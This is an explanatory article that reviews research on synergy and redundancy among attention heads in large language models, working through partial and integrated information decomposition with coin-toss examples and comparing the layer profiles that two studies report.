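# Synergy and redundancy across the layers of large language models

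## The claim and the concepts behind it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It is a stack of layers, each containing many small processing units. Much of the research on how these models work examines single units or small groups of them. Other research studies how information is distributed across all the units. Two units can carry the same information, which information theorists call redundancy. They can also carry information that is available only from both together, which is called synergy. In stereoscopic vision, for example, the brain recovers depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and neither image contains those differences by itself.

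In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues used synergy and redundancy to describe the inside of several open language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They claim that the middle layers of a trained model form a "synergistic core", while the layers near the input and output form a "redundant periphery". The claim has four parts, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

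One part of the claim is a layer profile. The researchers scored every unit by how far its interactions with other units lean towards synergy or redundancy, averaged the scores within each layer and plotted the averages against depth. The curve rises from the early layers to a peak in the middle, then falls towards the output. They report this shape for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families.

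The researchers also conclude that the profile comes from training and that the network's design alone does not produce it. They examined Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. In the earliest copies the scores look random, and the raised middle appears gradually as training goes on.

The researchers also tested how the units affect performance. When they switched units off in order, starting with the most synergistic, the model's predictions changed more than when they switched units off at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic units also lowered scores on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to the redundant ones. In one model, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, helped more when it changed only the synergistic half of the units than when it changed only the redundant half. Supervised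 training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

The remaining part of the claim is that the models resemble the human brain. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi and colleagues had found that redundancy in the brain is mostly associated with sensory and motor processing, and synergy with complex cognition.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. The scores could peak in the middle because of how the activity of single units changes over time, even if the units do no joint processing. Middle-layer units could matter a great deal to the output for reasons unrelated to synergy. A curve that resembles one from brain imaging could have a different cause. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the four parts together as a sign that synergistic processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence". That conclusion requires all four to be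 true, as well as much further argument.

### The parts of a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a model to predict the next token in a stretch of text, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, the software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 runs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat each generated token as one time step, so a unit's activity over an answer becomes a series with one value per token.

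The models in question are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. Each layer in turn computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no computing of its own, but it is the only channel between the components of different layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition about the architecture. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

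Each layer has two stages. In the first, multiple attention heads run in parallel. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It converts the stream vector of each token so far into a shorter vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. It gives each token a weight based on how well that token matches the current one. It then adds up the short vectors in proportion to their weights and converts the sum into a contribution to the stream. Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's output, but they do receive the same input, and this alone can make their activity rise and fall together.

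The second stage is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward block. It processes each token's vector separately. Some models replace the MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of smaller networks. A routing component activates only a few of these networks for each token.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used attention heads as their units in most models, but experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They left ordinary MLP blocks for future work, although these blocks hold a significant share of a transformer's parameters. For Gemma, Llama and Qwen, "a synergistic middle layer" therefore means a layer whose attention heads have synergistic scores, and the profile doesn't cover the MLPs in that layer.

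### Information in bits

To say that two heads "carry the same information" one needs a way to measure information, and the standard one comes from Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a pair of fair coins has 2 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about Y falls when an observer learns the value of another variable, X:

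I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If X is an exact record of the coin toss Y, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If X is the toss of a different coin, all the uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it detects relationships that do not follow a straight line, which ordinary correlation can miss.

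The mutual information I(X₁, X₂; Y) measures how much two sources, X₁ and X₂, together tell us about a target Y, but not how that information is divided between them. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate this with two letters. In one case, the first letter contains an encrypted message and the second explains how to decrypt it, so neither is useful alone. In the other, both letters contain the same plain message. Someone who receives both letters learns the same amount in either case, but losing one letter would lose the whole message in the first case and none of it in the second.

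Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to separate such cases. PID splits the total into four parts. Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, explain that there are exactly four because each of the two sources, taken alone, either provides a given piece of the total or doesn't. A piece is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each provide it on their own, unique to X₁ or unique to X₂ if only that source does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together.

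The four parts have to agree with the three quantities that Shannon's theory supplies:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₂

In the first example, a copied bit, someone tosses a fair coin, Y, and writes the result on two slips of paper, X₁ and X₂. Each slip carries 1 bit about the toss, and the two together still carry 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the equations have only one solution. The second slip adds nothing to the first, so there is no synergy and nothing unique to X₂. By the same reasoning, nothing is unique to X₁, so the whole bit is redundant.

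The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are separate tosses of a fair coin, and Y is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If an observer learns only that the first toss came up heads, the second is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the observer has gained 0 bits about it. The same holds for an observer who sees only the second toss. An observer who sees both knows Y for certain and has gained 1 bit. Since each source alone carries no information about Y, the redundant and unique information are both zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

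These examples also explain why Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected damage to synergistic units to do more harm. Destroying either source loses no information in the copied-bit example, but it removes all the information about the target in the exclusive-or example. Only an experiment on the model can show whether a pair of attention heads with a high synergy score behaves like the two coins.

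### The missing equation

Both examples have a single solution because they are extreme. In general there are three equations and four unknowns, and Shannon's theory contains nothing that would supply the fourth equation. What it does fix is the difference between synergy and redundancy. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives

synergy − redundancy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

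This difference is easy to compute, and some researchers have used it as a measure of synergy. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, combine a copied bit and an exclusive-or in a single system, which then has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. These cancel, so the difference is zero, as it would be if the system had neither.

Calculating synergy and redundancy separately requires an additional rule for how much of the information is redundant. The other three parts then follow. Because the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, a rule that gives a higher value for redundancy in a given pair also gives a higher value for synergy, by the same amount.

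A third example, the two-bit copy, shows most clearly how much the decomposition depends on the rule. X₁ and X₂ are again separate coin tosses, and the target Y is the pair of results. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2. Intuitively, each source contributes its own bit and nothing is shared or joint, which satisfies the equations. But they also hold if redundancy is 1 bit, unique information is zero and synergy is 1 bit, and for every value of redundancy between 0 and 1 bit.

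| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy, common-sense answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-bit copy, Williams and Beer's rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For each possible outcome of the target, Williams and Beer's rule takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about that outcome, then averages over outcomes. In the two-bit copy, both sources always provide 1 bit, so the rule counts 1 bit as redundant. The two bits are about different coins, but the rule compares only amounts of information and ignores whether the content is the same. Griffith and Koch call this result "palpably strange". Harder, Salge and Polani had this kind of case in mind when they argued, in *A Bivariate Measure of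 Redundant Information* (2012), that the rule does not fully capture the concept of redundancy.

A later and simpler rule has the same weakness. Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Adam Barrett introduced it for Gaussian variables, meaning variables that jointly follow the bell curve. With two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target it agrees with several competing rules, Williams and Beer's among them, which helps to explain its popularity. Putting MMI into the equations gives

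synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − the larger of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)

Synergy under MMI is thus the information the pair provides beyond what the more informative source provides alone. The less informative source never has any unique information, and anything it adds counts as synergy.

Some theorists dispute the common-sense answer to the two-bit copy. The target has four equally likely states, which can be renamed A, B, C and D. The new labels don't show that the target consists of two separate bits, and these theorists argue that independent sources may then share information about it, because both can rule out some of the same states. Griffith and Koch also consider a relabelled target, but they hold that each source's contribution remains unique, because one source still separates the first two states from the last two and the other divides the four states differently.

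Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID since 2010 and no consensus on the best. This is partly because some desirable requirements cannot all be met at once, and they list proofs of this. For example, no rule can ignore the order of the sources and the labels of the outcomes, match ordinary mutual information when there is one source, keep every part non-negative with three or more sources, and also find zero redundancy in the two-bit copy. Any figure for "the synergy between two heads" therefore depends on which rule the researcher chooses.

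### Why synergy matters for claims about emergence

People often call language models emergent, meaning that the whole does something its parts do not. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argued in October that most such claims are too vague to dispute. Under their proposed test, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, so an exclusive-or passes but a system of copied bits does not.

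This use of "emergence" differs from a better-known one. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that depend on a model's scale, and Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such abilities can be a product of the metric researchers choose. Riedl and Rosas want a criterion that does not depend on how performance is scored and that applies equally to attention heads, groups of AI agents and teams of people working with AI. They argue against using a simpler measure such as mutual information because it lumps redundancy and synergy together, and a claim about emergence needs to distinguish them.

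As stated, the test is a necessary condition. A single logic gate meets it, and few people would call a logic gate emergent in any interesting sense. However, Riedl and Rosas take a stronger position when they discuss human-AI teams, treating any positive amount of synergy as enough to meet the criterion.

The layer profile is the first of their three worked examples. They present the synergistic core as a general property of trained transformers and as causally necessary for abilities that require integration. They rely on the experiments of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and add no new measurements of language models. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers, so the second paper's interpretation of the first should not count as independent confirmation.

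The criterion and the example also involve information about different things. The criterion concerns information about task-relevant outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct. The scores behind the layer profile come from an extension of PID to two moments in time, and their target is the next activity of the same two units. A pair of heads could therefore be highly synergistic about its own future but irrelevant to the answer. Riedl and Rosas partly connect the two with a test they call emergence capacity, which checks whether two parts have positive synergy about their own joint future. A positive result means that the system could host some emergent variable, but it doesn't identify the variable or show whether it bears on the task.

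The choice of redundancy rule affects the result of this test. Suppose two parts never interact, and each keeps its own value from one moment to the next. Liardi and colleagues discuss a case of this type, in which two series predict their own futures well but have little to do with each other. They note that one would expect high unique information and little redundancy. If each part holds one bit and persists perfectly, the case is a two-bit copy. Both MMI and Williams and Beer's rule assign it a full bit of synergy, so it would pass as having emergence capacity even though the parts never interact. The layer profile is based on a narrower quantity, so this result does not necessarily apply to it. The example is still relevant to the language-model study, because its methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula and Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using MMI.

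Riedl and Rosas acknowledge much of this, including that MMI can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources and that the choice of parts, target, timescale and rule is not determined by theory. They advise researchers to repeat an analysis with a second rule from a different family and to test their software on cases with known answers, including the copied bit, exclusive-or and two unrelated bits. They also warn that decomposing recorded activity is not enough by itself to support a causal interpretation. For the synergistic core, they draw the causal evidence from the ablation and fine-tuning experiments.

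## How a synergy score is computed for an attention head

To score an attention head, researchers record one number for its activity at each token, compare that series with every other head's, and average the results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adapted the procedure from Luppi and colleagues, who had used it on regions of the human brain. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows nearly the same steps and gives more of the settings used.

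### From a prompt to a series of numbers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, part-of-speech tagging, basic arithmetic, common sense, abstract or creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding. Most are a single sentence. Examples include a request to correct "He go to school every day" and a request for a sport suited to the low gravity of Mars. The model generated 100 tokens in reply to each prompt. The layer profile uses scores averaged over all six categories, which range from simple to complex.

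At every generated token, the researchers recorded how strongly each attention head was active. A head's activity is the length, or L2 norm, of its weighted sum of the short vectors for the tokens so far:

activity at token t = ‖ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ ‖

Here vₛ is the short vector for token s and wₛ is its weight. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5.

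Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, whose vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it puts all its weight on the first token, its output is (4, 0) and its activity is 4. If it splits its weight evenly, the output is (2, 2) and the activity falls to about 2.8. If it puts all its weight on the second token, the activity is 4 again, although the output points in a different direction. The activity series therefore reflects how widely the head spreads its attention as well as the size of the vectors, and it does not record the output's direction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per token is a simplification. Their formula also measures the output vector before the head converts it into a contribution to the residual stream, so a head can have high activity and still add little to the stream.

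In DeepSeek V2 Lite, an expert's activity is the length of its output vector. The researchers do not explain what value they gave an expert at tokens where it was inactive.

### Pairs of heads and the time step

The next step treats every pair of heads as a system with two parts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,024 heads and 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. If the software analyses each pair separately for each of the 60 prompts, it must run more than 31 million analyses for this model.

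Each head in such a model has 1,023 partners, and only 31 of them are in its own layer. About 97% of its score therefore comes from pairs with heads in other layers, so a high average for a middle layer does not mean the heads in that layer work together with each other.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that a transformer, unlike a brain, has no single natural measure of time. The analysis uses one token as its time step, and every layer runs once within each step. It therefore treats heads in layers 5 and 20 as simultaneous, although layer 20 works on a residual stream that layer 5 has already changed. The scores describe how activity at one token relates to activity at the next, not how information moves up through the layers.

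### The sixteen atoms

Let 1 and 2 stand for the activity of two heads at one token, and 12 for both activities together. A prime marks the next token, so 1′ is the first head's activity one token later and 12′ is the activity of both heads one token later. The starting point is the time-delayed mutual information, the amount that the present state of the pair reveals about its next state:

I(12; 12′)

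Partial information decomposition (PID) could split this amount into four parts, using the two heads' present activities as the sources and the pair's next state as the target. That split would describe how the pair holds the information now, but not how the pair will hold it at the next token. For example, both heads might carry a piece of information at one token, but only one of them at the next.

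Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) therefore classified each piece of information twice in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) labels each piece as redundant, unique to head 1, unique to head 2 or synergistic, first in the present state and again in the next. The two labels can combine in sixteen ways, called atoms, which are written with an arrow from the present label to the next. For example, Red→Un¹ is information that both heads hold now and only head 1 holds at the next token.

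Mediano and colleagues sort the sixteen atoms into six kinds:

| Kind | What happens to the information | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | It stays in the same form | Red→Red, Un¹→Un¹, Un²→Un², Syn→Syn |
| Copy | One head holds it, then both do | Un¹→Red, Un²→Red |
| Transfer | It moves from one head to the other | Un¹→Un², Un²→Un¹ |
| Erasure | Both heads hold it, then only one does | Red→Un¹, Red→Un² |
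| Downward causation | The pair holds it jointly, then single heads do | Syn→Un¹, Syn→Un², Syn→Red |
| Upward causation | Single heads hold it, then only the pair does | Un¹→Syn, Un²→Syn, Red→Syn |

Atoms computed from recordings describe prediction, despite the use of the word "causation". Mediano and colleagues say the atoms can be interpreted causally only when the probabilities come from interventions on the system and some further conditions hold.

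The language-model studies use two of the sixteen atoms, both of which are forms of storage. Persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) is information that two heads hold only jointly at one token and still hold only jointly at the next. Persistent redundancy (Red→Red) is information that each head holds on its own at both tokens. The studies leave out the other fourteen atoms, which include information that moves from one head to another and information that a pair combines and passes to a single head.

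Mediano and colleagues developed the method for systems whose next state depends only on the present one, and they warn that it might miss relevant effects in other systems. A pair of attention heads doesn't meet this condition, because heads draw on all earlier tokens and take their input from a stream to which many other components contribute. The atoms therefore cover only the information that the pair's latest state contains about its next state.

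### A rule for redundancy at two moments

Nine of the sixteen equations needed come from Shannon's mutual information, one for each pairing of a source (1, 2 or 12) with a target (1′, 2′ or 12′). A PID redundancy rule adds six more, three with the present heads as sources and three with the future heads as sources. The last equation requires what Mediano and colleagues call a double-redundancy function, a rule for information that is redundant at both moments.

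The minimum mutual information (MMI) rule extends easily to this case. To find how much information a set of sources shares about a set of targets, one computes the mutual information between every source and every target and takes the smallest:

shared information = min I(a; b′), over all sources a and all targets b′

Applying the rule to every combination fills a four-by-four table, in which i and j stand for either head.

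| Present ↓ / next → | Redundant | Head 1 | Head 2 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | smallest of the four I(i; j′) | smaller of I(1; 1′), I(2; 1′) | smaller of I(1; 2′), I(2; 2′) | smaller of I(1; 12′), I(2; 12′) |
| Head 1 | smaller of I(1; 1′), I(1; 2′) | I(1; 1′) | I(1; 2′) | I(1; 12′) |
| Head 2 | smaller of I(2; 1′), I(2; 2′) | I(2; 1′) | I(2; 2′) | I(2; 12′) |
| Joint | smaller of I(12; 1′), I(12; 2′) | I(12; 1′) | I(12; 2′) | I(12; 12′) |

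Each entry is a cumulative sum, and most include several atoms. For example, I(1; 1′) is all the information that head 1's present activity provides about its next activity. It includes information unique to head 1 at both moments and information also present in head 2 at one or both moments, so it is the sum of Un¹→Un¹, Un¹→Red, Red→Un¹ and Red→Red. The bottom right entry includes all sixteen atoms.

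The totals form a lattice, ordered by which totals contain which others. Red→Red is at the bottom because its total contains no other atom, and Syn→Syn is at the top. Möbius inversion recovers the individual atoms by starting at the bottom and subtracting from each total all the atoms already found beneath it. No atoms lie beneath Red→Red (persistent redundancy), so it equals the entry in the top left corner, which is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head now and one head at the next token.

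### The formula for persistent synergy

Syn→Syn is what remains of I(12; 12′) after the subtraction of the other fifteen atoms. A shorter route starts from the PID equation for the difference between synergy and redundancy, rearranged to give synergy:

synergy = (both sources) − (source 1) − (source 2) + (redundancy)

*The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) explains that the ΦID lattice is the product of two PID lattices, one for each moment. The same pattern of signs therefore works when applied first to the next token and then to the present one.

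For the next token, take any present source a, which can be 1, 2 or 12, and let h(a) be the information that a provides about the next state of the pair only as a joint state:

h(a) = I(a; 12′) − I(a; 1′) − I(a; 2′) + min over j of I(a; j′)

Subtracting two numbers and adding back the smaller is the same as subtracting the larger, so this simplifies to

h(a) = I(a; 12′) − max over j of I(a; j′)

The redundant row of the table needs its own version, because each of its entries is already a minimum:

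h(R) = min over i of I(i; 12′) − min over i of I(i; 1′) − min over i of I(i; 2′) + min over i, j of I(i; j′)

Applying the signs a second time, now to the present token, gives

Syn→Syn = h(12) − h(1) − h(2) + h(R)

The last term of h(R) is Red→Red, the persistent redundancy. If the other fifteen totals stay fixed, choosing a rule that gives a higher value for persistent redundancy raises persistent synergy by the same amount, so the two scores are not independent measurements. PID has the same property.

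Mediano and colleagues describe several small coin-toss systems whose atoms they can calculate exactly, so the systems are good tests of the formula.

In one case, the two parts hold identical bits that persist. Either part's current bit determines both parts' future bits, so all nine mutual informations are 1 bit. Then h(12) = 1 − 1 = 0, h(1) and h(2) are 0 for the same reason, and h(R) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Persistent synergy is 0 bits and persistent redundancy is 1 bit.

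In another example, the pair preserves only its parity. Both parts are fair coins, and at the next step they take new random values that match if and only if the current ones do. One coin alone gives no information about the next state, and both coins together give no information about either single coin in the next state. Together they do determine whether the next two will match, so I(12; 12′) is 1 bit and the other eight mutual informations are 0. The formula gives h(12) = 1 and zero for the other terms, so persistent synergy is 1 and persistent redundancy is 0.

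| System | I(12; 12′) | h(12) | h(1) | h(2) | h(R) | Syn→Syn | Red→Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits that persist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair that preserves only its parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or written to one part | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy from part 1 to part 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exclusive-or scores zero here, although PID counts its whole bit as synergy. Part 1 at the next step records whether the two present coins differ, and part 2 is a new random toss. The bit is synergistic at the present step, but part 1 alone holds it at the next, so all of it belongs to Syn→Un¹. If a pair of attention heads combined two pieces of information and delivered the result to one head, the persistent-synergy score would not count it. None of these four systems has two parts that each persist without interacting, a case where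 the formula's result is less intuitive.

### Estimating the score from recordings

In these examples the probabilities are known. For attention heads, researchers have to estimate the nine mutual informations from the recorded series, and a reply of 100 tokens contains only 99 steps from one token to the next. Zhang and colleagues used a Gaussian estimator, which assumes that the four quantities (two heads at two tokens) jointly follow the bell curve. Under that assumption, the correlations between them determine every mutual information. For two single variables with correlation r,

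I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

and a similar formula, using the determinants of correlation matrices, covers the terms that involve both heads.

Mediano and colleagues use a simple linear system that illustrates how the estimate behaves. At each step, each of two units takes the value 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus new random noise. If the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in the other, every I(i; j′) is about 0.31 bits, I(12; j′) and I(i; 12′) are both about 0.46 bits, and I(12; 12′) is about 0.74 bits. The formula then gives

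Syn→Syn = 0.28 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.13 bits

while persistent redundancy is 0.31 bits. Now suppose the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.9, as might happen if both received much of their input from the same place. The time-delayed mutual information is still 0.74 bits, but persistent redundancy rises to 0.69 bits and persistent synergy drops to about 0.001. The rule by which the units influence each other is the same in both cases, and only the noise differs.

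The Gaussian assumption also limits the kinds of synergy the score can detect. In the parity example, no two of the four coins are correlated, so a Gaussian estimator would give a persistent synergy of zero, although the true value is 1 bit. Any persistent synergy that Zhang and colleagues found between attention heads must therefore come from linear correlations between the heads' activities.

### From pairs to heads and layers

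Once every pair has values for persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues average each measure over all the pairs that include a given head. They then rank all the heads in the model by average persistent synergy and by average persistent redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first to get the synergy-redundancy rank. A high value means that a head ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy.

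Zhang and colleagues subtract the average values themselves. They call persistent synergy a "composition" score and persistent redundancy a "preservation" score, but the atoms are the same. The choice between ranks and values can change the result, as three invented heads show:

| Head | Average synergy | Average redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference of ranks | Difference of values |
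|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.43 |

The three heads are equally synergistic when compared by rank, but head A is clearly the most synergistic when compared by value, because it has so little redundancy. The synergy values are almost identical, so nearly all the variation in the last column comes from redundancy. The same can happen in a real model whenever redundancy differs more between heads than synergy does.

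Ranks avoid that problem but lose the absolute amounts. The rank differences always add up to zero across the model, so unless the two rankings are identical, some heads will be scored as synergistic and others as redundant, even if every head has far more persistent redundancy than persistent synergy. A "synergistic" head in the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues is therefore synergistic relative to the other heads in the same model. In the scores of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, a positive value means that a head's average persistent synergy is greater than its average persistent redundancy.

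The last step is to average the synergy-redundancy rank over the heads in each layer, which gives the layer profile. To put models of different sizes on one graph, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1 and rescaled the scores so that each model's lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, because a model whose layers differ slightly can produce a curve as tall as that of a model whose layers differ greatly.

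### What the two studies specify

| Setting | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 prompts in six categories | 10 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
| Length of reply | 100 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Choice of next token | Not stated | Always the most probable |
| Activity of a head | Length of its output vector | Length of its output vector |
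| Time step | One token | One token |
| Standardised series | Not stated | Yes |
| Estimator | Not stated | Gaussian |
| Redundancy rule | Williams and Beer's formula in the paper; MMI according to Riedl and Rosas | MMI |
| Score for each head | Difference of ranks | Difference of values |

Zhang and colleagues standardised each series by shifting and rescaling it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This should not change the scores, because rescaling a variable changes neither its correlations nor its mutual information with others. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) rely on the same principle in *DIPHINE*, where they test a new ΦID estimator on simulated data distorted in reversible ways, which leaves the correct atoms unchanged.

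The redundancy rule matters more, because Williams and Beer's rule and MMI can disagree. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, blue or green. One source reports only whether it is red, and the other only whether it is blue. Each source carries about 0.92 bits about the colour, and together they carry 1.58. MMI compares the two averages, which are equal, and counts all 0.92 bits as redundant, leaving 0.67 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer's rule compares the sources for each colour separately. The first source provides much more information than the second when the ball is red, and much less when it is blue. The rule averages the smaller amount for each colour, which gives a redundancy of 0.58 bits and a synergy of 0.33 bits, half the synergy under MMI.

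In other cases the two rules give the same values, as Jansma and colleagues found for four simple systems with five sources, including a copied bit and a five-way exclusive-or. The rules also agree for Gaussian variables when the target is a single variable. But ΦID also uses the joint next state of two heads as a target, so this agreement does not cover the whole calculation.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues more likely used MMI than the formula they print. Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using MMI, and Rosas worked on both papers. The printed formula adds up terms over a target's separate outcomes, but vector lengths vary continuously, so using it as printed would mean sorting the lengths into bins. The researchers mention no such step. The formula also covers only one target, and they do not give a double-redundancy rule to go with it.

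They do cite the software they used, the public ΦID code from a laboratory at Imperial College London. Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!* describes the code as suitable for both continuous and discrete data, so naming the software is not enough to identify the estimator. Zhang and colleagues also used the public code, with the Gaussian estimator and MMI, so that combination was available. BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.AtomsPhiID*, part of a separate toolbox, also uses MMI. It defines persistent redundancy as the smallest of the four mutual informations between one variable now and one variable later, as in the table of totals above.

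If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used MMI without the Gaussian assumption, their scores would need to be read more cautiously. Riedl and Rosas call MMI the standard choice for Gaussian variables but say that it may be unsuitable in more general settings, where it is still an upper bound on redundancy. For ordinary PID, an upper bound on redundancy is also an upper bound on synergy, because the difference between the two is fixed. With ΦID, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues note, extending MMI to two moments can also produce negative atoms, which are hard to interpret as amounts of information.

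Galeano Muñoz and colleagues worked out how errors in the nine mutual informations affect each atom under MMI. If the errors are too small to change which mutual information is smallest in any comparison, persistent redundancy contains the error of only one of the nine. Persistent synergy combines the errors of four or six of them, and no other atom combines more. In their tests on simulated pairs of single variables, with 100,000 time points for training, the average error was about 0.001 for persistent redundancy and roughly 0.018 to 0.036 for persistent synergy. They estimated the mutual informations with a neural network, so these error sizes do not carry over to the language-model studies, but the count of errors applies to any estimator that uses MMI. With 99 steps per reply, the estimate for a single pair of heads is probably noisy. Averaging over hundreds of partners and dozens of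 prompts reduces random errors, but not errors that shift all the pairs in the same direction.

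## The layer profile recorded in trained models

Two research groups with no authors in common have published these scores layer by layer for trained language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found much the same curve in every model they plotted. Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later adopted the method and found profiles that vary considerably between models.

### One curve in four model families

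Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues map the rank of every attention head in Gemma 3 4B. The heads with synergistic ranks are concentrated in the middle layers and the redundant ones are nearer the input and output, so the layer averages form an inverted U. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues find the same shape in the attention heads of their Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and in the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite.

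The DeepSeek curve is evidence that the inverted U does not come from some peculiarity of attention, because experts are feed-forward networks. Riedl and Rosas rely on this agreement between heads and experts when they call the core a general property of trained transformers. But the evidence from experts comes from a single model. The router also leaves most experts idle at any given token, so an expert's activity series may reflect when the router picks it as much as how strongly it responds.

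Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers the core and the remaining layers the periphery. They don't specify a boundary between the two or give the depth of each peak in numbers. When they later add noise to "the core", they mean the top quarter of heads by rank, regardless of layer. Riedl and Rosas add that the scores measure synergy only between pairs. A layer could still score low if its heads held information jointly in groups of three or more.

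### Five more profiles

Zhang and colleagues drew ten questions at random from the GSM8K test set and had each of five models answer them, with no worked examples in the prompt. They computed three profiles per model. One uses attention heads, as in the original study. The other two treat each layer as a single unit; one uses the output of the layer's MLP, and the other uses the combined output of its MLP and attention.

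| Model | Attention heads | MLP output alone | MLP and attention combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Synergistic heads concentrate in early-to-middle layers | Smooth shift from redundancy towards synergy | Synergy concentrates at intermediate depth |
| Qwen3-8B | Synergistic heads concentrate in the middle layers | Gradual shift, with synergy stronger towards the later intermediate layers | Clear peak in the middle-to-late layers |
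| Qwen3-14B | Broad early-to-middle region | Synergy spreads over a wide interior range | Interior stands out more clearly from both ends |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers | Strong variation between neighbouring layers | Intermediate layers score higher, but unevenly |
| Gemma 3 12B | Broad, noisy interior region | Fluctuates with depth | Interior scores higher, but the curve stays uneven |

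Qwen3-8B, the model in the paper's main text, has the profile closest to the original claim. The other four models' profiles are in an appendix, and a summary table in the main text gives every model the same tick for "layer pattern", which hides most of the differences. It is also unclear which version of Gemma was profiled. It is labelled as the instruction-tuned version in the text but as the base version, which has had no instruction tuning, in several plot captions.

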